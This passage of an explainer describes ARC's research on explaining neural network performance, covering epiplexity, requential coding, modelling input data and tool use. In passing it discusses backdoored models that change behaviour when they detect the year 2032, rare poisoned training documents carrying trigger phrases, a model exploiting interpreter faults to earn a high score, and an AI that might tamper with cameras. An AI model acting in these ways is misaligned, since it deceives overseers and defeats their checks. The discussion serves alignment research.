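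Winer suggests giving ARC's estimator a series of such programs as advice. For AlphaZero, the first would be the short, slow recipe, and each later program would be longer and faster than the one before. Each might describe a distribution from which the network's unusual weights are a typical draw. That could turn a difficult network into an average case, the kind for which ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can match sampling. Winer admits that this part of the agenda contains many half-baked thoughts.

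ARC also wants to record a network's structure as it forms during training, because the finished network may be too hard to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that one can disguise any program so well that no efficient method can extract more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone disguised a network's weights this way, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless. ARC would need the training text to find an explanation during training, but the finished explanation would not have to contain the text.

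### Structure for a limited observer

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can find in data. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

length of the program + expected loss on the data,

both in bits. The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, and the remaining loss is its time-bounded entropy. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss.

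They tested this on rows of 64 cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A language model saw the starting row and had to predict the row after 48 steps. With rule 15, the loss fell to its minimum almost at once, so there was little structure to learn. With rule 30, the loss didn't fall at all, and the data looked random. With rule 54, it fell slowly for a long time, which indicates a lot of structure. There are only 256 rules of this type, so 8 bits are enough to identify one. An observer with unlimited computing power would need little more than those 8 bits in all three cases.

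More computing power can also reduce the structure a model has to learn. In another experiment with rule 54, models with little computing power had to learn about patterns that move along the row and collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly.

Finzi and colleagues also compared web text, chess games and small images. Text had the most structure, but even there structure made up only a tiny fraction of its information. Over 99% of the information in the images was random. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the measure to choose training data.

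Structure in this sense includes many memorized facts. Suppose "Obama" follows "Barack" 10,000 times in a text. A program that lacks this fact and treats all 50,000 tokens as equally likely needs 156,000 bits to encode those occurrences of "Obama". Storing the fact takes about 31 bits, so the best program will include it. Storing a fact that occurs only once saves nothing. The division between structure and randomness is therefore between facts worth storing and facts that aren't, rather than between rules and facts. An explanation based on the structured part could leave out most of the training text, but it would still contain a long list of facts.

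### Describing a model without its corpus

Prequential coding has to reproduce the exact training text, including everything the model never learns. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid this by describing a model trained on text it generates itself:

1. A "student" model generates many candidate texts from a known random seed.
2. A "teacher" model, itself trained on real text, selects one candidate. The selection rule ensures that the chosen text has the same probability as if the teacher had written it.
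3. The code records only the number of the chosen candidate. The student trains on that text, and the process repeats.

Each choice takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions. If the predictions match, the choice takes almost none. If the teacher gives "Obama" a probability of 1 and the student gives it a probability of one in a thousand, that token adds about 10 bits. The code therefore still includes the facts the student learns, but not the wording of the documents they came from.

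For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code took about 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, the code for a model the size of Pythia 2.8B would take 2.8 billion bits, less than a thousandth of the size of the plain training text. Pythia saw about five times as many tokens per parameter, so its code would probably be longer. When Qiu and colleagues compared models with the same loss, the larger ones had shorter codes, which suggests that the length of an explanation doesn't have to grow with the number of weights.

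The code describes the student exactly, but the student is only an approximate copy of the original model. The code also doesn't explain how the student works, since one has to repeat the training to recover the student from it. It does help explain performance on new text. Qiu and colleagues used a theorem that limits how much higher the loss on new text can be than the loss on the training text. The limit gets tighter as the code gets shorter relative to the amount of training data. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the upper bound on the loss on new text was lowest after about one pass, because after that the growth of the code outweighed the fall in training loss. But the measured training loss is an input to the theorem, so the theorem can't explain why that loss is low.

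### Learning the data and computing the rest

To explain the loss itself, Winer proposes learning a model of the input distribution from samples and then computing the network's behaviour from its weights. This is a compromise between including all the data and ignoring it.

Suppose each input is a number x drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean. A network outputs 1 if x is greater than 2, and 0 otherwise. We have T samples and want to estimate how often the network outputs 1. The true mean is 0, so the right answer is 2.28%.

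We could run the network on the samples and count. The variance of this estimate is 0.0228 × 0.9772 / T, or about 0.0222/T.

Alternatively, we could average the samples to estimate the mean, then compute how much of a Gaussian with that mean lies above 2. The variance of the average is 1/T. Near the true mean, a small error in the average changes the computed fraction by 0.054 times as much, because 0.054 is the height of the curve at 2. The variance of the computed fraction is therefore 0.054²/T, or about 0.0029/T, which is 7.6 times smaller than with counting. With 1,000 samples, the typical error is 0.17 percentage points instead of 0.47.

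The advantage is much larger for rare events. A value above 5 has a probability of about 3 in 10 million, so 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain none. Counting then gives an estimate of zero, while the typical error of the computed estimate is about 16% of the true probability.

This explanation doesn't have to contain the 1,000 samples. For a Gaussian with known variance, the samples' average contains all their information about the mean, so one can discard the samples after calculating the average.

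The result depends on the Gaussian assumption. Suppose the inputs instead follow a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Then 2.96% of values exceed 2, but our calculation still gives about 2.28% however many samples we collect. Above about 560 samples, counting the values that exceed 2 has a smaller expected squared error than the calculation. For values above 5, the computed probability is about 1,500 times too low. One could notice the mistake by checking the fit, since about 14 of every 1,000 samples would be more than 3 away from zero, compared with about 3 for a Gaussian.

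No known simple family of distributions fits human text, so ARC would need a far more flexible model of the data. Winer mentions inputs produced by passing Gaussian noise through a generative network with unknown weights. ARC has spent very little time on such cases, but Winer now sees them as "a series of bounded technical questions" that ARC hasn't got around to.

A model of the data that includes memorized facts can't be as short as an average. Explaining the low loss on 1,000 random answers still takes all 2,000 bits of those answers. But Pythia 2.8B can have stored at most about 10 billion bits of facts, or 0.2% of the size of its plain training text. An explanation would also need to include how often those facts come up, but it could leave out the documents.

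### Why the data may be a black box

Learning about inputs from samples seems to conflict with ARC's rule against assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Winer applies this rule to the model but not to the data. Gradient descent has adjusted the model's weights to make its behaviour look good to people, and possibly to deceive them, but the processes that generate the data haven't been selected this way.

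Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its good behaviour in earlier tests is no evidence about what it will do then. The share of people who ask for homework help may also change by 2032, but nobody has selected today's questions to hide that change.

Winer allows for one exception, data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful text in the training data. Much other human text, such as propaganda and spam, is also meant to mislead, but it mostly targets readers and search engines. A random sample of the corpus will contain such text about as often as the whole corpus does, which is enough for estimating an average loss.

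Poisoned documents can be too rare to find by random sampling. If 100 out of 100 million documents contain a hidden trigger phrase, a random sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Missing them hardly affects the estimate of the average loss, but a rare and dangerous behaviour could depend on those documents.

Text written by models is a more serious problem for Winer's argument. Suppose an older model wrote a tenth of the corpus, and that it too will behave differently in 2032. Its weights went through the same kind of selection as those of the model we want to explain. We can still explain the loss on the existing corpus by sampling the text the older model has already written. But if we want to predict the loss on text it will write later, we can't assume that the new text will resemble the old.

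If the older model's weights are available, one could treat it as another computation to be explained, along with the human data it learned from. Without the weights, its future text has to remain a black box, and Winer's reason for trusting black boxes doesn't apply. Even a person who collects model-written text may select the passages that look best, which may make the older model appear better than it is.

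### Interpreters, search engines and people

A model that uses tools also depends on things outside its weights. Matolcsi asked how an explanation could cover them. If the model runs code, its success depends on the Python interpreter working properly. The explanation has to involve what is on the web if the model searches it, and human nature if the model talks to people.

ARC's earlier answer was that the explanation should contain as much information about memorized facts as the model does. Matolcsi objected that this may change the question. An explanation limited to the information in the model might show why the model's own estimate of its performance is high, but ARC wants to explain why its actual performance is high.

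In a 2026 reply, Christiano still aimed to explain the model's actual success. The explanation would include learned facts about the environment, such as the fact that a calculator returns accurate results. Suppose a model writes the right expression for 90% of a set of word problems, and an interpreter evaluates 99.9% of those expressions correctly. The model then gets at least 89.9% of the answers right. One would derive the 90% from the model's weights and a model of the word problems, and learn the 99.9% from samples.

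But the model generates the expressions that the interpreter runs. Even if the interpreter fails on only one in a million ordinary expressions, training may have taught the model to send expressions that trigger a fault and earn a high score. Samples of ordinary expressions wouldn't reveal this. One would have to study the expressions the model sends and explain from its weights why it sends them. One could in principle derive the interpreter's faults from its code, but one couldn't do the same for people who answer a model's questions, because there is no such code for them.

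People and other AI systems raise a further difficulty, because we often explain what they do by their goals. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop because its employees are competent and stocking the shelves is their job. Relying on a similar explanation can be dangerous when an AI guards a diamond. If all we know is that the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show the diamond, we can't tell whether it is protecting the diamond or tampering with the cameras. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work. Matolcsi never learned which goal-based explanations ARC would accept.

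Christiano agrees that if an AI builds another AI, both the first AI and its developers will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. ARC plans to offer alignment methods to AI systems that do AI research, just as it does to human researchers, but doesn't promise to remove that uncertainty. Christiano is fairly optimistic about learning facts about the environment, and thinks that if ARC fails at this, it will probably also fail to explain networks in well-defined settings such as a Python interpreter.
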